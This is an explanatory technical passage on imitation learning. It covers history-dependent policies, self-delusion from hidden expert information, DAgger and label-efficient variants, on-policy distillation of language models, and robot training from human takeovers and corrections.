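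Older policies trained with squared error scored above 1, meaning they relied too much on their past actions. Diffusion policies had the opposite problem and scored far below 1. Training diffusion policies to reconstruct past actions as well as predict future ones tripled the average success rate of those with long histories.

Later work found that this remedy helps only on some tasks. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) attribute the remaining failures to histories missing from the demonstrations. One task was to enter a seven-digit password, so the policy had to track how many buttons it had pressed. When they also trained the network to predict this number, its accuracy improved on held-out expert runs but fell from 86 to 18 per cent on its own runs, and its success rate dropped from 56 to 19 per cent. The network had learned to count only in histories that looked like the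 expert's. Predicting longer chunks of actions reduced the problem. So did showing the policy only frames of important events, such as button presses, because clumsy and smooth runs then look similar.

Pretraining can help as well. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) gave a large pretrained policy, π0.6, several seconds of visual memory. On dexterous tasks that did not require memory, it performed as well as the version without memory, whereas many earlier policies had got worse when given memory. They attribute this to pretraining data that varied in speed and quality and included internet videos. The policy used memory noticeably less well when they added it only during fine-tuning. That comparison supports introducing memory during pretraining but does not isolate the effect of varied data.

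The robot also kept a written record of its progress, which led to the same mismatch between histories. Human demonstrators usually pick up a bowl at the first attempt, so "pick up bowl" appears once in their records. A robot that fails three times records the same entry three times, a pattern it never saw in training. Summaries that left out failed attempts worked much better.

### When the expert knows more than the learner

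Sometimes the expert acts on a fact that the learner cannot observe, unlike the driver's reason for braking, which was visible in the image. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

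These predictions are correct while the expert is choosing. But if the model picks a box at random and treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it would the expert's, it predicts the prize with certainty whichever box it picks. The true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a delusion.

With repeated choices, the error can outweigh direct evidence. In their second example, one of five slot-machine arms pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows the best arm, θ, and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. After the learner pulls arm a and sees outcome o, the two ways of updating are

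P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

if the expert chose the arm, and

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

if the learner chose it. The notation do(a) marks an action that did not depend on θ.

If the learner pulls arm 3 and gets nothing, the correct formula lowers the probability that arm 3 is best from 20 per cent to 8 per cent. The other formula raises it to 33 per cent, because it treats the learner's pull as if an expert had made it. An expert would be six times more likely to pull arm 3 if it were best, while a failure would be only three times less likely, so under this formula each failed pull doubles the odds that arm 3 is best. After ten failures in a row, it puts the probability at 99.6 per cent.

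Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for twenty pulls. Two of the three deluded learners settled on a wrong arm, while all three that used the correct formula ended up mostly pulling the best one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* and found settings where a cloned policy was still repeating its first random choice after 2,000 steps.

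Delusion looks like copying the previous action, but more recordings of the same kind would not remove it, even if they contained every possible sequence. If the learner opens box 2 in a recording where the expert opened box 1, the recording does not show what would have happened next. A different recording that starts with box 2 may come from a different arrangement of the boxes. An engineer can test for delusion by forcing the model's first action and reading its predictions. A model has the problem if it predicts the prize in whichever box it is forced to open. This error appears after a single action, before the model could have drifted into an unfamiliar state.

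On-policy expert labels can repair it. The learner acts, and the expert, who knows the hidden fact, says what it would have done at each step. In these data the learner's own pulls carry no extra information about the right answer, so the network learns to rely on the outcomes instead. Swamy and colleagues prove that the learner's average reward can then approach the expert's over a long run, under two main conditions. The observations must eventually reveal the hidden fact, and early mistakes must be recoverable. The one-shot box problem meets neither, so even with labels the learner wins only half the time.

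Another test used a simulated running robot that had to match a hidden target speed and saw only whether it was running too fast or too slow. Giving the policy five steps of history made behavioural cloning perform worse but caused no sharp decline with DAgger.

Language models can have the same problem, because their earlier output becomes part of their input. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that names Maxwell as the author of a text and then treats its own statement as evidence. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the input already establishes the hidden fact.

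Another option is to limit the expert's information. Simulated driving experts often receive the exact position of every car, including cars hidden from the learner's cameras. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) made such an expert ignore road users outside the learner's view, slow down at night and leave more room when turning across traffic. The expert's score stayed the same, but the learner's rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on a benchmark of long routes.

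### Demonstrators who disagree or fall short

Behavioural cloning does not distinguish a good demonstration from a bad one. If several people record demonstrations and training minimises log loss, the ideal result is a mixture of their policies:

π(a | s) = Σᵢ wᵢ(s) πᵢ(a | s)

where wᵢ(s) is demonstrator i's share of the recorded steps in state s. With squared error, the policy averages their actions instead, as in the example of steering around a post.

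Slow demonstrators can contribute most of the training data. If a skilled operator finishes a task in 100 steps and a clumsy one takes 300, an equal number of demonstrations from each gives the clumsy operator three quarters of the data. The operator's identity is also hidden from the policy. If the policy's input includes its own history, it might make one clumsy movement, infer that the clumsy operator is in control, and continue in the same style.

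The shortfall from the optimal policy π* has two parts:

J(π*) − J(π) = [J(π*) − J(π_E)] + [J(π_E) − J(π)]

The first bracket is the demonstrators' own shortfall, and the second is what the learner loses by copying them imperfectly, including compounding error. Scoring the demonstrations separates the two. If the demonstrators succeed 60 per cent of the time and the policy 58 per cent, a perfect copy would gain only two percentage points.

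Filtering or reweighting the demonstrations can reduce the first part, but it is hard to tell which demonstrations to remove. *CUPID* (2025) found that choosing demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality sometimes gave worse results than choosing them at random. Its method runs the trained policy, estimates how much each demonstration raised or lowered the policy's expected return, and keeps the highest-ranked demonstrations.

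Even a correctly performed demonstration can be harmful. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Both movements were equally common in the training data, but horizontal pulls appeared more often against a white background, and the policy learned to associate them with it. A method called CUPID traced the failures to the horizontal pulls filmed against white, and after the data were rebalanced, the policy succeeded in 84 per cent of trials. A competing method, which compared successful and failed runs, wrongly attributed the failures to the book on top.

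Filtering can also remove too much. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) scores each recorded step by how much it helps the policy predict a small set of good demonstrations. Selecting steps by their average effect over the whole set tended to pick many near-identical steps and leave large parts of the task uncovered. Using each step's largest effect on any single example instead kept more variety, including steps that mattered in only a few situations.

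## Expert labels on the learner's own states

Even carefully chosen demonstrations cover only the situations that the demonstrators got into. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) lets the learner act and asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the method and proved that it keeps errors from compounding when the expert could recover from them.

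### The DAgger loop

The basic version has five steps:

1. The expert does the task a few times, and the program trains a first policy on these demonstrations, as in behavioural cloning.
2. The policy runs on its own, and the program records the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. The program adds the new state-action pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
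5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for N rounds, and the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

In the six-square example, the half-trained robot sometimes wanders onto the left-hand squares, which the demonstration never covered. The expert would label the bottom-left square "up" and the top-left square "right". These labels stay in the dataset after the robot stops visiting those squares, so later training does not erase what it learned from them.

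Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person supplied the correct steering for each image, and a simple linear controller learned to set the steering five times a second. With behavioural cloning, extra laps of demonstration did not improve the driving, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to get back to the middle of the track. DAgger collected one lap per round, or about 1,000 labels. The kart almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after 15.

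In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so a policy cloned from it often left Mario stuck once he was pressed against one. DAgger's policies got stuck in the same places, but the planner labelled those states, and later policies learned to jump free.

Early policies can also waste the expert's effort by visiting states that a better policy would never reach. To reduce this, the expert can take some of the actions during data collection, acting at each step of round i with probability βᵢ while the learner acts otherwise. When β halved each round, Mario got slightly further than when the learner had full control from the second round on (3,030 units against 2,980, on stages about 4,250 units long). Ross and colleagues suggest that the planner's occasional moves got Mario unstuck and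 so produced more varied data.

### Why the errors stop compounding

Each retraining changes the policy, which changes the states it visits, so a new policy might always fail somewhere that no earlier policy had been. Ross and colleagues show that this cannot go on indefinitely, using a result from online learning. In online learning, an algorithm makes a series of choices and finds out the loss function for each round only after it has chosen. Here the choice in round i is a policy πᵢ, and the loss function is

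ℓᵢ(π) = E[ℓ(π, s)], with s drawn from d^(πᵢ)

which measures how badly any policy π matches the expert on the states that πᵢ visits.

Regret in this setting compares the algorithm's choices with the best single policy in hindsight. An algorithm is called no-regret if

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min_π (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π) ≤ γ_N

for some γ_N that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. One such algorithm, "follow the leader", always picks the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far. DAgger does this when it retrains on the whole dataset. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere at least as fast as some fixed parabola, γ_N shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N.

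The second term, written ε_N, is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. By the inequality, the average of ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is at most ε_N + γ_N, and at least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average. Since ℓᵢ(πᵢ) measures a policy's error on the states it visits itself, that policy makes few errors when it is in control.

The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last. The number of rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to T, and the guarantee is weak if no policy in Π can match the expert in all the states collected. The loss of a neural network is not strongly convex in its weights, so the theorem gives a reason to expect DAgger to work for modern policies but does not prove that it will.

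A low error rate still leaves open how much each error costs. That depends on the task's recoverability, μ, the most that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over straight afterwards:

μ = max [Q^(π_E)(s, π_E(s)) − Q^(π_E)(s, a)]

where the maximum is over all states, actions and time steps. On the six squares, the detour to the left costs 8 − 6 = 2, but the step into the stairwell costs 8 − (−10) = 18, so μ is 18. A small μ means that the expert can repair any mistake cheaply.

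To see how μ enters the bound, imagine a run in which the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. With t = 0 the expert does everything, and with t = T the learner does. Raising t by one changes who chooses a single action, in a state that the learner has reached. The change costs nothing if the two agree and at most μ if they disagree. Adding up all T changes gives

J(π_E) − J(π) = Σₜ E[Q^(π_E)(sₜ, π_E(sₜ)) − Q^(π_E)(sₜ, π(sₜ))] ≤ μTε

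where each sₜ comes from the learner's own run and ε is its average rate of disagreement there. The sum counts any later mistakes by the learner at the steps where they occur, so no mistake has to pay for the ones after it. In the 100-step task with a 1 per cent error rate, the bound is one unit of reward if the expert can undo any mistake at once (μ = 1), but 100 units if nobody can (μ = 100). When μ is as large as T, the bound is quadratic again and DAgger has lost its theoretical advantage.

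### What DAgger asks of a person

DAgger requires someone to choose actions without being in control. In the kart game, the person's joystick positions served as labels while the learner steered. People normally steer by turning a little, seeing what happens and adjusting. The kart does not respond to a labeller, so they must judge from the picture alone how far they would have turned. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, note that labels given afterwards can be inconsistent and that labelling whole runs takes a lot of effort. Twenty laps of the kart game need about 20,000 labels, or more than an hour of continuous steering.

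Collecting these labels also means letting the learner make mistakes. The game puts a kart that falls off the track back on it, but a real car needs a safety driver. As *TILDE* (2026) describes, many robotics projects therefore use a variant in which a person watches the robot and takes control when it needs correcting.

### Counting runs or counting labels

Whether this effort is worthwhile depends partly on how one counts it. Foster and colleagues count complete runs. Their log-loss bound for behavioural cloning grows with R_max/n, where n is the number of runs and R_max is the most reward a run can bring. The corresponding bound for DAgger grows with μT/n. If each step earns at most one unit of reward, R_max is at most T, so DAgger's bound is no better unless μ is well below 1.

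An example shows why interaction may not help. Suppose two possible experts behave identically except in icy weather, which occurs in one run out of n and lasts for the whole run. Each wrong action on ice adds one unit of loss, so μ is 1. Over n runs, there is about a 37 per cent chance that the learner never sees ice. It then has to guess which expert it is copying, and a wrong guess adds T units of loss in every icy run. The expected loss is about 0.18T/n whether the learner or the expert was in control during training, because neither can cause icy weather.

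Foster and colleagues also construct tasks in which interaction does help:

- **Separate policies for each step.** If the policy class shares no weights between steps, the bound for DAgger improves on the bound for cloning by replacing R_max with μ.
- **An expert that is hard to copy but easy to correct.** In a two-step task, the expert's first move can be random and very complicated, while the right response to any first move is simple. Cloning has to learn the complicated move, but DAgger can get it wrong and learn the response.
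- **States that reveal the expert's policy.** A learner that deliberately goes somewhere the expert never would can sometimes find out quickly which policy it should copy. DAgger gains nothing here, because it does not explore on purpose.

Li and Zhang measure the expert's work in single labelled states rather than whole runs. Their algorithm, STAGGER (state-wise DAgger), runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert to label it, updates the policy and repeats. In the example with ice, one label from an icy run identifies the expert, so labels for the remaining steps add nothing. With a thousand labels, STAGGER can sample a thousand runs, while demonstrations containing the same number of states cover only ten runs of 100 steps.

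With a deterministic expert whose policy is in Π, STAGGER's final policy satisfies

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ μT · (log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ))/N

with probability at least 1 − δ, where N is the number of labels. Now suppose that an interactive label costs C times as much as one state in a recorded demonstration. The price of N labels then buys CN demonstrated states, or CN/T demonstrations, and the cloning bound becomes roughly R_max · T · log|Π|/(CN). STAGGER has the better guarantee if C is well below R_max/μ. For a 100-step task with one unit of reward per step and μ = 1, that ratio is 100, so an interactive label could cost many times as much as a demonstrated state and still be worth buying.

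This result does not contradict Foster and colleagues. Under both results, labels for a full run may be no more informative than a full demonstration, but STAGGER does not need labels for the full run.

However, this approach needs a fresh run for every label, and Li and Zhang do not count the time and effort those runs take. If each attempt took 30 seconds, the limit in Cowling's ball-and-basket task, 400 labels would require more than three hours of robot time, plus the time to reset the scene. A person may also need to watch what happened just before a state to understand it, which would raise C.

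Li and Zhang compared the methods on four simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using runs of 1,000 steps and trained networks as experts. When labels and demonstrated states cost the same (C = 1), STAGGER learned faster and more steadily than cloning, with larger gains on the harder tasks than on Ant and Hopper, the easier ones. With half as many labels (C = 2), it still matched or beat cloning on several tasks, and for the two-legged Walker the results suggest it would remain ahead at C = 3. These ratios are far below what R_max/μ could allow, and nobody measured C for a human expert.

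The comparison may also favour STAGGER because its labelled states are more varied, regardless of whose states they are. The cloning program received consecutive states from one demonstration after another. In the hybrid experiments, the budget of 400 labels on Hopper and Ant covers less than half of a single 1,000-step demonstration, whereas STAGGER would draw one label from each of 400 runs. Training a cloning program on 400 states from 400 different demonstrations would show how much of the gain comes from variety alone.

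Starting interactive learning without demonstrations is also inefficient when early mistakes end the run. Li and Zhang illustrate this with a car on the edge of a cliff. A wrong move on the edge ends the run, while a wrong move on the safe slope beside it leads to a rest area that the expert never enters. A cloned policy learns to drive along the edge but not how to leave the rest area. A policy trained with STAGGER keeps falling off the cliff before it has covered much of the road. The hybrid WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from demonstrations, then needs only a few interactive labels to learn how to leave the rest area. On the simulated robots at C = 2, the hybrid did better than either method alone when the budget was divided suitably between demonstrations and labels.

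### When the expert is another language model

A language model can serve as the expert without the difficulties a human labeller has. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The simplest method is behavioural cloning on text the teacher has written. But when the student writes by itself, it may soon be continuing text that the teacher would never have produced. This mismatch between a model's training text and its own text is called exposure bias, and it is the language-model version of the shift from the expert's states to the learner's.

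DAgger had already improved results on a simple task, reading handwritten words one letter at a time. The program used its guess for the previous letter to help identify the next. It identified 83.6 per cent of letters correctly when training always supplied the true previous letter, and 85.5 per cent when DAgger trained it using its own guesses for that letter.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. Let sₜ be the prompt plus the text so far, aₜ the student's next token, π the student and q the teacher. The usual objective is to minimise

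L(π) = E[Σₜ log(π(aₜ | sₜ)/q(aₜ | sₜ))]

where the student generates all the text. This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution over answers is from the teacher's. "Reverse" means that the average runs over what the student writes. Forward KL averages over what the teacher would write.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that training in practice treats log(q/π) as the advantage of each token, where q is the teacher's probability for the token and π is the student's. If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is log 0.1 ≈ −2.3, and the update makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is about +0.47, and the update makes the token more likely. The student therefore gets feedback on every token instead of one reward for the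 whole answer.

Reverse KL penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability, but hardly at all for leaving out good answers the teacher might have given. DAgger's objective is slightly different, and *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that DAgger's retraining step corresponds exactly to minimising forward KL on text the student has written, with earlier rounds kept in the dataset.

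*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies on-policy distillation to quantized models, whose weights have been rounded to save memory. Rounding to fewer than three bits per weight slightly disturbs every prediction. Ordinary distillation on fixed text restored most of the models' ability to answer short questions, but not their ability to reason at length. Across three sizes of Qwen3, the models kept 56 per cent of their original score on a mathematics test with answers of about 130 tokens, 27 per cent on one with answers of about 410 tokens, and 16 per cent on one with answers of about 3,200 tokens. The longer tests are also harder, so length may not explain the whole decline, but the failures look like compounding error. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 70 per cent of the smallest model's answers ended in a repeating loop, compared with 12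 per cent before quantization.

On-policy distillation cut the loops to 17 per cent. It also doubled the share of the original MATH-500 score that the models kept, from 35 to 70 per cent on average across four models and two levels of rounding. Chen and colleagues also continued the ordinary distillation for the same number of steps, and the on-policy version did better in all 16 comparisons. In one, it scored 45.6 per cent on MATH-500, against 23.2 per cent for ordinary distillation.

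These comparisons do not isolate the effect of training on the student's own text. The on-policy runs also used rewards for correct answers and working code, unlike the ordinary runs. Both used the same learning rate, which may have suited one better than the other.

### When the teacher cannot rescue the student

A teacher's judgement of a student's text is useful only if the teacher can still continue that text well. In an experiment in *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation*, a larger model finished partial answers written by a smaller one. The larger model's accuracy fell closer to the smaller model's as the partial answers got longer. In DAgger's terms, the student's mistakes had become hard for the expert to recover from. Training the student on only the first 30 per cent of each answer's tokens worked about as well as training on all of them, while training on the last 30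 per cent taught it almost nothing.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call this problem reversed exposure bias, because the teacher, rather than the student, now receives unfamiliar text. When the teacher rates a step as implausible, their program returns to the last sound step and has the teacher continue from there. The student's training text includes the error followed by the correction, so the student can learn to recover. This raised performance on reasoning tests by roughly 3 per cent on average.

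Unfamiliar text can also make training unstable. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the score is −13, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. In *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply reverse KL mainly to tokens that the teacher might plausibly have written, and elsewhere train the student on the tokens the teacher prefers. They also let the student continue from openings written by the teacher. Plain on-policy distillation raised a small model's average on three mathematics tests from 41.3 to 46.8 per cent, and their version raised it to 49.9.

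### Whether tuned imitation does as well

Some of on-policy distillation's reported advantage comes from comparing it with weak baselines. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) trained several specialised teachers from one starting model, then tried to combine their skills in a student that began from the same model. They tuned the learning rate separately for each distillation method and used only prompts that a teacher had answered successfully. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student was trained to copy the teachers' successful answers.

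Ordinary fine-tuning and on-policy distillation performed almost equally well. With an eight-billion-parameter student, fine-tuning recovered 98.2 per cent of the teachers' gains on a mix of mathematics, instruction-following and database tasks, and on-policy distillation recovered 97.9 per cent. On three tasks that require many steps of interaction, the figures were 99.0 and 99.3 per cent. But on-policy training used 14.8 times as many GPU-hours on the mixed tasks and 23.1 times as many on the interactive ones, not counting the one-off generation of the teachers' answers. Most of the extra time went on generating the student's text. When the expert is a model, labels take few resources and the learner's runs take many, which is the opposite of what Li and Zhang assume.

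The best learning rate for fine-tuning was about five times the best rate for on-policy training, so comparing them at the same rate can be badly misleading. Xie and colleagues repeated four published comparisons with better-tuned fine-tuning on successful answers, and the on-policy advantage shrank in all of them. In one, the score for fine-tuning rose from the published 28.8 to 75.2, and the score for on-policy distillation rose from 63.1 to 78.0. In three of the four repeats, they tuned the settings on the same tests they reported, so the exact scores may be somewhat too high.

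Equal scores make sense when the student starts as a copy of the model its teachers came from, because it can probably represent whatever they learned. Foster and colleagues found no general benefit from interaction under a similar assumption. A heavily quantized student may be unable to match its teacher, which could be why Chen and colleagues saw such large gains.

But a test with larger teachers complicates this explanation. When eight-billion-parameter teachers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on the interactive tasks, fine-tuning recovered 99.3 per cent of the teachers' gains and on-policy distillation only 73.3 per cent. Fine-tuning also lowered the student's scores on other kinds of task by an average of 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation. A developer who needs only the new skill would choose fine-tuning here, but one who wants to preserve the student's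 other abilities has a reason to use on-policy distillation.

Interaction may also help more when the expert makes mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a proof by Sriraman and colleagues for experts whose answers contain random errors of a known kind. With such experts, the number of examples needed to learn from recordings alone can grow exponentially with task length, but it grows only polynomially if the learner can query the expert.

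## Human takeovers as training data

When an expert takes the controls from a robot, the robot gets correct actions for states it reached itself, as in DAgger. The timing is also informative, because people mostly step in when something looks wrong and otherwise leave the robot alone. Several methods learn from this timing, but when people step in depends on what they expect the robot to do, and those expectations change as the robot learns.

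### Who decides when to switch

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, the person decides when to take over from the robot's current policy. The person steers the robot out of trouble and then hands back control. The program adds the person's actions to the dataset and retrains the policy, as in DAgger. Unlike someone labelling a recording, the person can feel the robot respond. They can also leave the robot alone while it is doing well.

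However, somebody has to watch the whole time and, as Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) point out in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, keep predicting where the robot is heading. Their system shows the robot's predicted path on the screen. When the person steps in, the program treats the person's action as better than the robot's at the next few predicted states too, so one takeover yields several training examples. Looking further ahead covers more of the dangerous states, but the person's action is less likely to suit the later ones.

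ThriftyDAgger is robot-gated, meaning the robot decides when to ask for help. It asks when its situation is unfamiliar or when it estimates a high risk of failure. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, warn that people are sensitive to delays and timing, and that asking them to take control in brief bursts can make a moving system unstable. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) argues that criteria based on uncertainty adapt poorly as the policy changes. Its method instead trains a network to predict when the person would step in, so requests become rarer as the robot's actions become more like the person's.

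### Three ways to learn from the timing

Suppose a car drives well for 90 steps and drifts for 10, and then a person takes over for 15. HG-DAgger trains only on the last 15 steps. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), the method of Spencer and colleagues, also uses the first 100. It turns each part of the record into a constraint on a learned action value Q. If B is the lowest value that the person considers good enough, and higher values are better, the constraints are:

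- Q(s, a) ≥ B for the robot's actions while the person leaves it alone
- Q(s, a) < B for the robot's actions just before a takeover
- Q(s, a_h) > Q(s, a) during a takeover, where a_h is the person's action and a is any other

The robot then chooses the action with the highest Q-value. If the expert doesn't take over, EIL treats the robot's actions as good enough, but not necessarily the best available. In driving tests, EIL learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute.

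*RLIF* (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback; Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) turns the timing of takeovers into a reward. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets zero. An action k steps earlier has a discounted return of −γᵏ, which for γ = 0.99 is −0.90 ten steps earlier and −0.61 fifty steps earlier. Because the policy is trained to avoid takeovers rather than copy the corrections, the robot can end up better than the person who corrects it. For example, if a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard, while one trained to avoid takeovers can learn to slow down sooner.

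Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated experts of different skill levels. In the table, 100 is the score of a good reference policy. In the Pen task, a robot hand turns a pen, and Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 73 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 29 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109 | 80 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 25 |

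A separate value function decided when these simulated experts stepped in, so RLIF could learn from much better judgement than the experts' actions showed. When the takeovers came at random moments, RLIF's average score on Pen fell from 78 to 35. Results also worsened as the value function became less accurate. With a real person supervising a robot arm, RLIF learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in six rounds, or 20 minutes including resets, and succeeded in every test.

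MILE (model-based intervention learning) includes a model of the person's decision. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, assume that people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, since they usually have to act before they see its next move. If a_h is the action the person would take, the probability of a takeover is

P(takeover | s, a_h) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

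where a′ comes from π̂, the policy the person believes the robot has, and c is the effort of stepping in. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If π̂ is accurate, the first two terms give the advantage of the person's action over the robot's policy.

In the six-square example, the chance of a takeover depends heavily on what the person believes about the robot. Suppose c is 4 and the person would go up from the starting square, which has a Q of 8. They expect the half-trained robot to get 3 on average, so the probability of a takeover is Φ(8 − 3 − 4) = Φ(1), or 84 per cent. If they know that the improved robot always goes up, the probability is Φ(8 − 8 − 4) = Φ(−4), or almost zero. But a person who has not noticed the improvement will still take over 84 per cent of the time.

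MILE trains one network for the policy and another for π̂. It assumes that the person chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q), so differences in Q equal differences in the log-probabilities of the person's actions. This lets MILE use the policy it is learning in place of Q. Half of the loss measures how well the two networks predict whether the person takes over, so periods without takeovers also affect the policy. The other half is the log loss on the person's actions.

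In a study with ten people, this model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network classifier did. On a task of fitting a block through a matching hole, MILE reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three episodes each, while the imitation methods it was compared with improved little. It also did well in simulation, but the simulated person followed MILE's own model of takeovers. Korkmaz and Bıyık leave open what happens when the person's mental model of the robot is wrong.

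### How trust changes the record

EIL and RLIF treat the person's standard as fixed. But a supervisor who has seen a robot recover from ten small mistakes may wait longer before correcting the eleventh. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, model this with a threshold, α. The person steps in when the errors of the last w steps add up to more than α:

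c(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c(s_t, a_t) > α

Here c(s, a) is the cost the person assigns to an action. Suppose a car starts to drift and each step adds a cost of 1. The person takes over at the sixth step if α = 5, and at the twenty-first if α = 20. If the program marks only the last five steps before a takeover as bad, it will treat the first 16 steps of the longer drift as approved. The corrections also change, because a person who takes over late shows how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the road.

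In simulation, late takeovers made less effective training data than prompt ones. Zhu and colleagues imitated growing trust by raising the threshold for a takeover as the policy improved, so they did not measure whether trust causes delay. Their human supervisors sometimes waited to see whether the robot would recover, and sometimes reacted too late. The proposed remedy is to ask people roughly how late they were. The program then learns a cost function that assigns a higher cost to any stretch that led to a takeover than to stretches that passed under an equal or stricter standard.

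In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 participants supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 25 per cent of trials for one group and 75 per cent for the other. People more often withheld necessary corrections from the incompetent robot, and gave the competent one more unnecessary corrections. The researchers had expected people to miss more of the competent robot's errors, as greater trust in it would suggest. Effort may partly explain the result, since the incompetent robot needed correcting in 48 of 64 trials and the competent one in only 16.

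Each participant saw only one level of skill, and the robot only appeared to learn, so the experiment can't show how one supervisor changes as a robot improves. But it gives a reason not to treat the absence of a takeover as approval, especially when the robot is unskilled. It also suggests that pooling takeovers from early and late policies can mix different standards. Under RLIF, the same action in the same task could receive a reward of −1 from one supervisor and 0 from another.

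People may also take over in response to the robot's progress over several steps, rather than just its latest action. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, and used a well-trained value function to score the robot's situation and actions. The latest action scored about the same whether or not the person stepped in, but takeovers tended to follow stretches in which the situation's score had stopped rising or had fallen. Tests using a model of takeovers based on progress over several steps ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real people, while a model based on the latest action agreed less well. However, the researchers had tuned the progress model on human data and compared only six algorithms.

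The corrections were often worse than ordinary demonstrations, and the final policies preferred different actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections to guide exploration, giving a small bonus to actions taken during a takeover. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this bonus would also raise the value of the actions that led to the takeover, so the robot could learn to get into situations that require one. To prevent this, the method estimates the value of later states with a second value function that ignores the bonus. On real robots, it achieved success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than the alternatives with almost 30 per cent less human effort.

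### Combining corrections with practice

A robot can also practise alone, with people taking over only where needed. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The method, RECAP, is used to train π∗0.6, a version of the company's π0.6 model.

The robot attempts a task, sometimes with an operator ready to take over, and people judge whether each attempt succeeded. Every step before the end costs 1, success adds nothing, and failure brings a large penalty. For successful attempts, a value function V learns to predict minus the number of steps remaining. The advantage of a stretch of N steps is then

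A = −N + V(s_{t+N}) − V(s_t)

Suppose V predicts that 400 steps remain and, 50 steps later, that 330 remain. The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot progressed 20 steps faster than expected. If the second prediction were 370, the advantage would be −20.

During training, the policy receives a text label with each example, "positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task and "negative" otherwise. It learns to predict the action that goes with each label, and at run time it receives the positive label. This method, called advantage conditioning, lets the policy train on poor attempts without learning to repeat them.

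Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever V predicts. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always make good corrections. The corrections in the *Q-OIL* study were often poor, although trained operators may do better than its participants.

When folding varied laundry and making espresso, the model trained with RECAP completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, and failed about half as often. Its success rate was 90 per cent or more on every task except varied laundry. The trained robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

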